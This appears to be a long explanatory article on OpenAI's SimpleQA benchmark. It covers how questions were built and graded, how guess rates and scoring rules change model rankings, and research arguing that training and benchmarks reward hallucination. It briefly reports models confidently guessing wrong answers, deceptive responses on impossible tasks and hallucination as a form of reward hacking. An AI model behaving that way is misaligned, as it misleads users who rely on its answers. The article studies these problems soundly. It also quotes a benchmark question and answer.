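# SimpleQA: correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions across language models

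## What SimpleQA asks and how its answers are scored

SimpleQA tests how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, recall facts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released it on 30 October 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, mostly about details that few people could recall from memory. A model must answer from its parametric knowledge, the facts it can recall from training without search or other tools. Each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, whereas most tests of language models give zero for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance.

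SimpleQA addresses the problem of hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In the accompanying research paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

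### Why the questions are short, and where they come from

Measuring hallucination in ordinary chatbot use is laborious because a long response can contain dozens of factual claims, and a grader would have to find and check every one. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, by including only questions with a single, undisputed answer. They left open whether a model that does well on short questions also gets its facts right in long responses. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes a test of this that asks a model the same five questions one at a time and then together in one long query.

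OpenAI hired people, whom it calls AI trainers, to browse the web and write the questions. One published example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno. Each question had to make clear what kind of answer was expected. Trainers could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", because both Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin are good answers, so they had to ask which city or which company. Answers also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a television series typically had to name the season. Every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023.

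The questions also had to be hard. While writing each one, the trainer saw responses from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one with the older GPT-3.5 so that the set would include some easier questions and distinguish between smaller models. Because the trainers discarded every question that all four models got right, an accuracy of 40% on SimpleQA does not mean that a model fails on 60% of the questions people ordinarily ask it. The trainers also discarded questions that all four models declined to answer, since the rule required an actual error. The set therefore favours questions that OpenAI's models answer wrongly. Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models and found that they did not score highly either. The questions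 are therefore likely to be hard for models in general, though this result does not rule out some bias against OpenAI's own.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. A question was kept only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Science and technology is the largest topic, with 858 questions, ahead of politics and art. About a third of the answers are dates and about a quarter are people.

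Finally, a third trainer answered a random 1,000 of the finished questions and matched the agreed answer 94.4% of the time. Wei and colleagues manually reviewed the 56 mismatches. In 15 cases the automatic grader had wrongly rejected a correct answer, and in 13 the third trainer had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 came from faults in the questions themselves. For instance, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years. From these 28 cases, they estimated that about 3% of the whole set, or some 130 questions, is faulty. That error rate was tolerable when the best models got fewer than half the questions right, but it becomes a serious problem as scores approach 100%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues,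 2025) later provided a corrected set of 1,000 questions.

### The three grades

A language model grades each response. It receives the question, the reference answer and the response, along with a page of worked examples, and returns a letter for one of three grades. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two, but they did not formally study how well the grader works.

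Their example, which OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) repeats, is the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that gives his name is correct, with or without the minutes of his goals. "I don't know the answer to that question" counts as not attempted, and so does advice to look it up online. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. A response that names Weghorst and then continues, "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure", is also incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer despite the hedge.

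A right answer is still graded correct if the model says it is unsure. The grade depends on whether the model committed to a specific claim and whether that claim was true, not on how confident the response sounds. The grader's instructions apply this quite strictly. If a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children and replies that it doesn't know them but that he has three children, the response is graded incorrect, because he has two. Had it given the right number and no names, it would have been graded not attempted. If the reference answer is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted.

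These rules make grading easy and repeatable, but they lose information. A date that is off by one day is marked incorrect, as is a date in the wrong century. A wrong answer is less likely to mislead a reader if the model warns that it may be wrong, but it gets the same grade with or without the warning. Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a false trichotomy for this sort of reason, though they prefer it to a division into only right and wrong.

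### Accuracy, error rate and guess rate

The grades give three shares that add up to 100%. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions a model answers correctly, which Wei and colleagues call "overall correct". The *error rate* is the share of all questions it answers wrongly. The rest are *abstentions*, responses that give no specific answer.

None of these isolates what a model does when it does not know. For that one needs the *guess rate*: of the questions that a model does not get right, the share that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. The definitions give an identity:

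error rate = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

A model's error rate can therefore fall because it knows more or because it abstains more often when it doesn't know the answer. If two models both have a guess rate of 50%, but one has an accuracy of 20% and the other 80%, their error rates are 40% and 10%. The second model makes a quarter as many errors because it knows more, since the two are equally inclined to guess when they don't know.

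Not every wrong answer counted in the "guess rate" is necessarily a guess. The model may confidently hold a false belief, and the grade does not distinguish this from guessing. Lucky guesses are counted as correct answers, though they should be uncommon when the answers are exact dates and proper names. The rate also depends on the instructions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions from professional fields, tell models to answer only if they are confident. The research organisation Epoch AI instead encourages guessing in its runs of the corrected question set, with a prompt in its *SimpleQA Verified* that describes the exercise as "a guessing game, not a test". Guess rates obtained under such different prompts are not comparable.

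In published tables, "hallucination rate" can mean either the error rate or the guess rate. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, the hallucination rate on SimpleQA is the share of all questions answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis, the testing company where Jackson and colleagues work, instead divides the wrong answers by all responses that are not correct. The current edition of its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses the same definition and includes partly correct answers, a grade that SimpleQA lacks, in the denominator. OpenAI lists gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, with an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 40%. Under Artificial Analysis' definition, the same results give a hallucination rate of 40 ÷ 45, or about 89%.

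Even OpenAI uses the term "hallucination rate" inconsistently. Elsewhere in the system card, it means the share of factual claims that contain an error, measured on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The chart in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) shows a hallucination rate of 61.8% on SimpleQA for the older GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues had found 60.8% wrong answers and 1.0% abstentions, which add up to 61.8%, so OpenAI apparently counted abstentions as hallucinations for that model.

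### Two ways to make one number

A ranking needs a single score, and Wei and colleagues discuss two. The one in their results table is the *F-score*, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. A harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of its two parts, so a model cannot score well by answering only the few questions it is sure of. Write C for the share of all questions answered correctly and A for the share attempted. The two parts are then C and C/A, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

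F = 2C / (1 + A)

Suppose a model abstained on a question but could have guessed, with probability q of being right. In a test of N questions, the guess would add q/N to C on average and exactly 1/N to A. This raises the expected F-score when q is greater than C/(1 + A), which equals F/2, or half the current score.

Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with spotting the weakness, proved only that a guess raises the F-score when it is more likely right than wrong. The actual threshold is half the model's F-score, so it is never above 50%. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right, and a weaker model gains from even less likely guesses. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, had derived the same threshold for programs that sort items into two classes. They also showed that a classifier that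 cannot distinguish its better predictions from its worse ones maximises the score by labelling every item positive. Similarly, a model that cannot distinguish its likely right answers from its likely wrong ones would maximise its SimpleQA F-score by answering every question.

The alternative is a *penalty score*, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and minus p for a wrong answer. A guess with probability q of being right scores q − p(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q exceeds p/(1 + p). This threshold is 50% at p = 1 and 90% at p = 9, and it no longer depends on how the model does on other questions. At p = 0 the score is plain accuracy, and any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Most tests share this feature, which Kalai and colleagues blame for much of the guessing that models do. A model can follow the threshold only if it can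 estimate its own chance of being right, an ability called calibration, which Wei and colleagues measured separately.

Kalai and colleagues use the formula in reverse, deriving the penalty from a required confidence t. They propose stating t in the question and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), so that 75% confidence corresponds to a penalty of 3 (their text mistakenly gives 2). School examinations have long used similar rules, including India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT.

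Wei and colleagues concede that the choice of p is somewhat arbitrary. Artificial Analysis uses p = 1 for the main score of its own test. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would score 0 and would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested. The company now avoids the combined score in its broader ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* instead gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the guess rate a weight of 5%. This still rewards a model that always abstains, which would receive a third of the marks available for these two measures.

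The 2024 results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much the choice matters. The guess rates and penalty scores below are calculated from the published shares, and penalty scores are in points per 100 questions.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 38.2% | 28.9% |
| Error rate | 60.8% | 36.1% |
| Abstentions | 1.0% | 35.0% |
| Guess rate | 98.4% | 50.8% |
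| F-score | 38.4% | 35.0% |
| Penalty score, p = 0.2 | 26.0 | 21.7 |
| Penalty score, p = 1 | −22.6 | −7.2 |
| Penalty score, p = 9 | −509.0 | −296.0 |

GPT-4o hardly ever abstained. Per 100 questions, it gave 9.3 more correct answers than Claude and 24.7 more wrong ones. The two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is p = 9.3 ÷ 24.7, or about 0.38. GPT-4o leads if the penalty is smaller, and Claude leads if it is larger. The F-score puts GPT-4o ahead because it penalizes errors lightly. At GPT-4o's level, a guess raises the F-score if its chance of being right is above 19%, the same threshold as with a penalty of 0.24.

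A penalty of 0.38 corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 27%. GPT-4o was the better choice for someone settling a pub argument, who would rather have an answer with a one-in-five chance of being right than no answer. Someone who had to act on the answer, and wanted it to be at least as likely right as wrong, was better served by Claude. At the penalty matching that 50% threshold, however, both models scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher than either.

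## How many questions models get right, from GPT-4o to the models of 2026

GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly in October 2024. In November 2025, Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, the corrected set of 1,000 questions. Both models answered without search. Accuracy rose unevenly between the two. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached 62.5% in February 2025, but OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, scored lower.

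| Model | Accuracy on SimpleQA (OpenAI's tests) | Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified (Google's tests) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 38.2%, later 44% | 34.4% |
| o1 | 47% | – |
| o3-mini | 15% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | – |
| o3 | 54% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 55% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 72.1% |

OpenAI published the scores of o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, along with GPT-4o's 38.2%. The other scores in the first column come from the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, which also gives the higher figure for GPT-4o. Haas and colleagues at Google measured the scores in the second column in September 2025, except Gemini 3 Pro's, which Google published when it launched the model. At that launch, Google also reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, eight fewer correct answers than Haas and colleagues had measured.

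The eight-question gap between o3 and GPT-5 in Google's test is well within chance, because sampling error alone can move a score on 1,000 questions by about three percentage points in either direction. The 17-point gap between the two Gemini models is far too large to be due to chance.

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's biggest model, scored higher than the company's newer models. OpenAI called it "very large and compute-intensive" and warned at its launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers. The SimpleQA table in the GPT-5 system card omits GPT-4.5, so it doesn't show that an earlier OpenAI model had scored higher than any model listed.

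### GPT-4.5 knew more and guessed as often

OpenAI reported a hallucination rate on SimpleQA of 37.1% for GPT-4.5 and 61.8% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure includes abstentions; without them, it is 60.8%. GPT-4.5's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 99.6%, which leaves 0.4% for abstentions.

The guess rate therefore hardly changed. Of the 37.5% of questions that GPT-4.5 did not get right, it answered 98.9% wrongly, compared with 98.4% for GPT-4o. With GPT-4o's guess rate, its error rate would have been 0.375 × 0.984, or 36.9%, slightly below the actual 37.1%, so the whole improvement came from knowing more. GPT-4.5 got about 1,050 more questions right than GPT-4o, and it declined about 17 of the roughly 1,600 it did not get right.

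GPT-4.5 had a lower error rate, which supports OpenAI's description of it as a model that hallucinates less. But when it could not answer a question, a false answer was as likely as before.

From o3 to the reasoning version of GPT-5, accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 54% to 55%, while the error rate fell from 46% to 40%. On these rounded figures, o3 never abstained and GPT-5 abstained on 5% of questions, so about five points of the six-point fall in errors came from declining to answer.

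### What size adds and what reasoning adds

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. A capital city appears in that text many thousands of times, but the founding date of a small town may appear on only two or three pages. Each occurrence changes the model's parameters only a little, and training on other text can weaken that change. A larger collection is more likely to contain an obscure fact or to repeat it, and a model with more parameters can store more such facts before they interfere with one another.

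Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from this. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has not learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. SimpleQA consists largely of facts of this kind, including many dates and names.

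GPT-4.5's result fits this explanation, though it does not come from a controlled experiment. OpenAI increased the computing power and data but also changed the model's architecture and training methods, and it did not publish how much each change contributed.

The second way of improving models is reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before it answers. Reasoning cannot replace missing facts. The small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4.5, but on SimpleQA it got only 15% right, compared with 62.5% for GPT-4.5. A competition problem contains the information needed to solve it, whereas a model can't work out who won the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award if it has never come across the name. The larger o1, which also reasons before it answers, was three times as accurate as o3-mini on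 SimpleQA.

Reasoning seems to help a model that has the facts. o1 scored about nine points above GPT-4o. In the GPT-5 system card, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scores nine points above gpt-5-main, which answers directly, and o3 scores ten points above GPT-4o. A few questions do require reasoning, such as the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. But Haas and colleagues classified only 3.7% of their 1,000 questions as requiring reasoning and 7.3% as requiring several steps. Those questions could account for a nine-point gain only if the models without reasoning failed nearly all of them.

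Some of the gain therefore probably comes from better recall. A model that writes out what it has learned about a person may retrieve the detail it needs, or reject its first candidate because that person was born too late. This is plausible but untested here, since the paired models may also differ in pretraining.

### How Google cut 4,326 questions to 1,000

SimpleQA's question writers sometimes drew many questions from the same source. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions, 2.7% of the set, about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Other clusters cover the codes of regional transport offices in India and the *South Park* episodes in which particular events happen. A model that has learned one such list well raises its score by far more than the list's share of human knowledge would justify.

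The following table shows how they reduced the set, with the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the questions left after each step.

| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Allow each source page only once | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respect publishers' restrictions on AI use | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
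| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

They looked for near-duplicates by comparing the questions' meaning and exact wording. They then removed 809 questions whose source websites had set controls on the use of their pages by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. When choosing which of several questions to keep, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly.

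They then used models with search to look for sources that contradict the answer key, and removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions (12%) and corrected others. Wei and colleagues had estimated that only about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. The figures differ partly because hard questions had been favored, and a question with a wrong answer key looks hard because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. The 12% is therefore too high an estimate for the original set, but 3% may well be too low.

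The original instructions required a number to match the key to its last significant figure. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the key lists 8,282, and the original grader rejected an answer of 8,333. The new key allows anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The permitted margin is about 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, while small counts must still be exact. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 1.9 points, so SimpleQA counts some near misses as errors.

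Cleaning had made the test easier. To leave room for improvement, Haas and colleagues removed a final 73 questions that the leading models all got right, which brought the score back almost to where it started. Average scores on the two sets are therefore close because two adjustments offset each other, and their closeness doesn't show that the faults in the original were harmless.

The preference for hard questions also affected some models more than others. Compared with the full set, F-scores fell by 3.5 points for GPT-4o, 4.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, but rose by 2.9 for o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. GPT-4o and earlier Claude and Gemini models had helped to select the questions, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point, which is within chance. A lead of three or four points on SimpleQA Verified over one of the models whose scores fell could come from the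 selection alone.

### When two scores are not comparable

GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly in one OpenAI table and 44% in another. The difference is about 250 questions, too many for chance. OpenAI says in the GPT-5 system card that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models and "may vary slightly" from those it published at launch. It updated GPT-4o repeatedly under the same name, and a later version could well recall more. GPT-4o's successor, gpt-5-main, got 46%, which is eight points better than the GPT-4o of 2024 but only two points better than the version it replaced.

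Results also vary with who runs the test. On the full set of 4,326 questions, Haas and colleagues at Google measured an F-score of 55.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.5% for GPT-5. OpenAI's own figures for the reasoning version of GPT-5 work out to an F-score of about 56%, which would put it slightly ahead. The two companies may have used different graders or different settings, such as how long the model reasons. Google's claim to have led in September 2025 holds for its own runs, but the published figures do not show which model knew more.

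A worse problem is contamination, which occurs when test questions and their answers get into a model's training data. On a mathematics test, contamination may show when a model reaches the right result without valid working. SimpleQA tests only recall, so its scores can't distinguish a model that memorised the test's answers from one that learned the facts elsewhere. The questions and answers have been public since 2024, and copies can end up in training data by accident. Epoch AI suspects contamination in Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and flags this next to the model's results.

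SimpleQA Verified does not solve this problem because its questions come from the same public set. A better check would be to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the model's accuracy drops.

Search changes the result even more. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect performance on SimpleQA Verified when models may use tools. The question writers had to supply web pages containing each answer, so a model with a search engine only has to find one of them. Its score then measures searching and reading rather than parametric knowledge. Some leaderboards list scores with and without search in the same column, which can make a small model with search appear to know far more than GPT-4.5. It is worth checking whether a model had access to the web, especially if it scored above 90%.

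### What OpenAI reports for GPT-6

The models of 2026 are harder to compare with earlier ones. Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified on new models and reports plain accuracy, but on 27 August 2026 it added an instruction to guess to its prompt and retired every score measured without it. A model that used to abstain can now score higher through lucky guesses and answers it previously withheld, so the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

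OpenAI has turned to other tests of factuality. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, measures hallucinations on three sets of prompts. One represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, another consists of conversations in which users had flagged an error, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access looks for false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the report's two models, had an error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets.

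OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no SimpleQA score in its section on hallucinations. OpenAI instead uses conversations in which users flagged a factual error, and measures how often a response contains any factual error and how often the model repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. The same test is the only one listed under hallucinations in two later OpenAI reports, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI said that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, makes about half as many mistakes as its predecessor, according to the news report *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026).

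These conversations are closer to what people use ChatGPT for than questions about the founding dates of Colombian towns. But they are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test. They also come from failures of earlier models, and OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. If some of the flagged errors came from the baseline model, a successor that is no better overall would still appear to improve, because the test was selected partly for the baseline's mistakes.

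Nor can the new test replace SimpleQA as a measure of knowledge, since it counts only errors.

### Short answers and long ones

A correct answer on SimpleQA shows that a model can retrieve a fact, but not that it will state it correctly in the longer responses that people usually receive. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* found that 16 models' answers to single questions systematically disagreed with their answers to the same questions within a long query. A model could give a fact correctly on its own and get it wrong in the longer response. Accuracy also varied with a question's position in the query, and right and wrong answers tended to come in runs.

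The GPT-5 system card compares models on prompts from two public tests: LongFact, which asks for detailed responses about particular objects or broad concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. To grade each response, o3 listed its factual claims and checked them on the web in batches of ten. When neither model could browse, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. On SimpleQA, the same two models were one percentage point apart in accuracy and six points apart in error rate.

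Short-answer accuracy would not have predicted a fivefold difference between o3 and GPT-5. Lenient grading probably doesn't explain the difference, because o3 graded both models' responses, and any bias towards its own would have narrowed the gap.

The mismatch may arise partly because a model writing a biography can choose what to include. If it is unsure what year someone earned a degree, it can leave the year out and still write a useful biography. When a SimpleQA question asks for that year, the model can only answer or abstain. The long-form tests calculate error rates as a share of the claims a model makes, so they do not penalise omissions.

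GPT-5 seems to have lowered its error rate by getting better at choosing which claims to make, not simply by writing less, at least when it could browse. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the same OpenAI system card, shows that its responses contain 7.2 correct claims on average, compared with 7.7 for o3. Only 4.5% of its claims are incorrect, compared with 12.7% for o3. These rates are approximate, because human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on only 75% of claims. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA barely reflects this improvement.

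## Why some models decline to answer and others guess

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its small reasoning model o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini. The two get nearly the same number of SimpleQA questions right, but o4-mini answers almost all of them, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declines about half. Kalai and colleagues use the pair as their main example of how an accuracy score hides guessing. The guess rates and F-scores below are calculated from the published shares.

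| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Abstentions | 1% | 52% |
| Guess rate | 99% | 33% |
| F-score | 24% | 30% |

Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave two fewer right answers than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses p points, the two models tie at p = 2 ÷ 49, or about 0.04, and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher at any larger penalty. Someone would prefer o4-mini only if they valued a right answer more than about 25 times as much as they minded a wrong one. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy places o4-mini higher because it sets the penalty at zero.

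Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reran o4-mini and the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, on all 4,326 questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When they told it that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure, abstentions fell to 1.5% and accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above the 20.2% that o4-mini scored with the same instruction.

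The second run also suggests, roughly, that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly. When pressed to answer, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, of which about six were right. The accuracy of these extra answers was about 9%, compared with 43% for the answers it gave without being pressed.

### The argument that benchmarks teach guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute guessing to how models are trained and scored. A model can't learn to predict arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts from pretraining. It could answer "I don't know" when asked about them, but most benchmarks score that answer zero, the same as a wrong one. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so the models learn to guess.

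Suppose a test has 3,650 questions about people's birthdays, and two models have learned none of the answers. One model always names a date, so it has a 1-in-365 chance on each question and will get about ten right. The other always declines to answer and gets none right. A ranking by correct answers places the first model higher, even though it gave about 3,640 wrong answers.

The claim about pretraining has a proof, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half from error-free training text and half picked at random from all plausible false statements. A language model can sort the pile if one counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. With |V| for the number of true ones, the theorem is

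share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × share of the pile sorted wrongly − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

Each kind of sorting mistake leads to false output. A false statement that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. True statements that the model rejects each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of its output. A calibrated model must still put as much total probability on statements below the threshold as the training text does, and false statements make up the rest of that probability.

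Nobody can tell true birthdays from false ones without having seen them, so a calibrated model will invent some. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the rule of thumb gives a minimum error rate of 20%. The exact bound is somewhat lower because it subtracts half a percentage point for birthdays, the model's calibration error δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The last term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million. For a perfectly calibrated model, the theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

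The theorem limits what pretraining can achieve, but that limit may not hold after post-training, which can make the model a less calibrated predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good responses.

To show that a model could abstain, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a database of answers and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. A language model has a harder task because it must judge which facts it has learned. They point out that a small model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some must estimate its confidence. GPT-5-mini's 43% and 9% are better evidence than the database program that a real model can make this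 judgment, at least roughly.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten tests from four popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4 points, while a fair response containing factual errors gets 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other well-known tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) also give no credit for abstaining. On the multiple-choice tests, even random guessing scores higher on average than abstaining.

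The survey covers only ten benchmarks, though they are prominent ones. HELM, the collection behind one of the four leaderboards, contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the correct answer. In one, the question is whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb, but the text says only that both ran from the explosion. Most of the ten benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, reasoning or following instructions. A model that learns to always submit a program on a coding test won't necessarily learn to make up birthdays, and the survey can't show whether it does.

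### Whether benchmarks are the cause

The last step of the argument, that benchmarks lead models to guess, is unproven. In a talk, Santosh Vempala, a co-author of both papers, said that pretraining "provably encourages hallucinations", but described the recommendation for post-training as something "we suggest". OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed effect is indirect, through developers who choose data, training methods and model versions partly by their scores.

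In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the incentive exists. They had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the model abstained. In the table, penalty scores are in points per 100 questions, with p = 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty score | Penalty score with check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
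| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The check reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, but would adopt it if they counted errors against the model. This is good evidence that the incentive is real, but it doesn't show that any developer has rejected such a method because of a leaderboard.

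gpt-5-thinking-mini is evidence both for and against the argument. It scored slightly lower on accuracy than o4-mini, as the argument predicts for a model that abstains. But OpenAI made reducing factual hallucinations a focus of GPT-5's training. It trained and released gpt-5-thinking-mini while the popular benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, so those benchmarks cannot have forced the company to build a model that guesses.

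OpenAI also gave gpt-5-thinking, the larger reasoning model, tasks that were impossible to complete and rewarded it for admitting this. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, gpt-5-thinking gave a deceptive response in 9% of cases, compared with 87% for o3. Yet it abstained on only 5% of SimpleQA questions, so this training apparently did little to make it admit when it didn't know a fact.

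In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 35% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-4o on 1%. Benchmarks can't explain such a large difference, because all the large developers are ranked on the same leaderboards. Most of the gap must come from how each company chose to train its model.

The reward used in training is a likely reason that some models guess and others decline to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that vary how much reward a model gets for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward reduced wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the idea that models guess because training rewards guessing.

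The incentive to guess may also come from human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate responses during training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model trained on their ratings can learn to sound sure whether or not it knows the answer. If these ratings are the main cause of guessing, much of it would continue even if leaderboards were reformed.

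*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking* (2026) also criticizes Kalai and colleagues for attributing hallucination to both missing knowledge and bad incentives without separating the two experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest response differs. The paper describes this as complementing the original argument rather than correcting it.

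The second run of GPT-5-mini partly separated the model's behaviour from its knowledge, because the instruction to guess changed only the behaviour. But that run changed the incentive stated in the prompt, not the one in training, so it can't show how the model acquired its default behaviour.

Kalai and colleagues have answered two more general objections. The first is that researchers disagree about what a hallucination is, which InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) also mentions. Their mathematics does not require an agreed definition, because it applies to any set of statements that one chooses to call errors. The second is that more knowledge and web search will make the question irrelevant. They reply that some questions have no answer anyone can find, and that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever a search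 fails.

### Reasoning does not always bring restraint

When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in October 2024, it reported that its first reasoning models, the o1 series, abstained more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help the models identify questions they could not answer. This is plausible because a model that writes out several candidate answers may then rule them all out.

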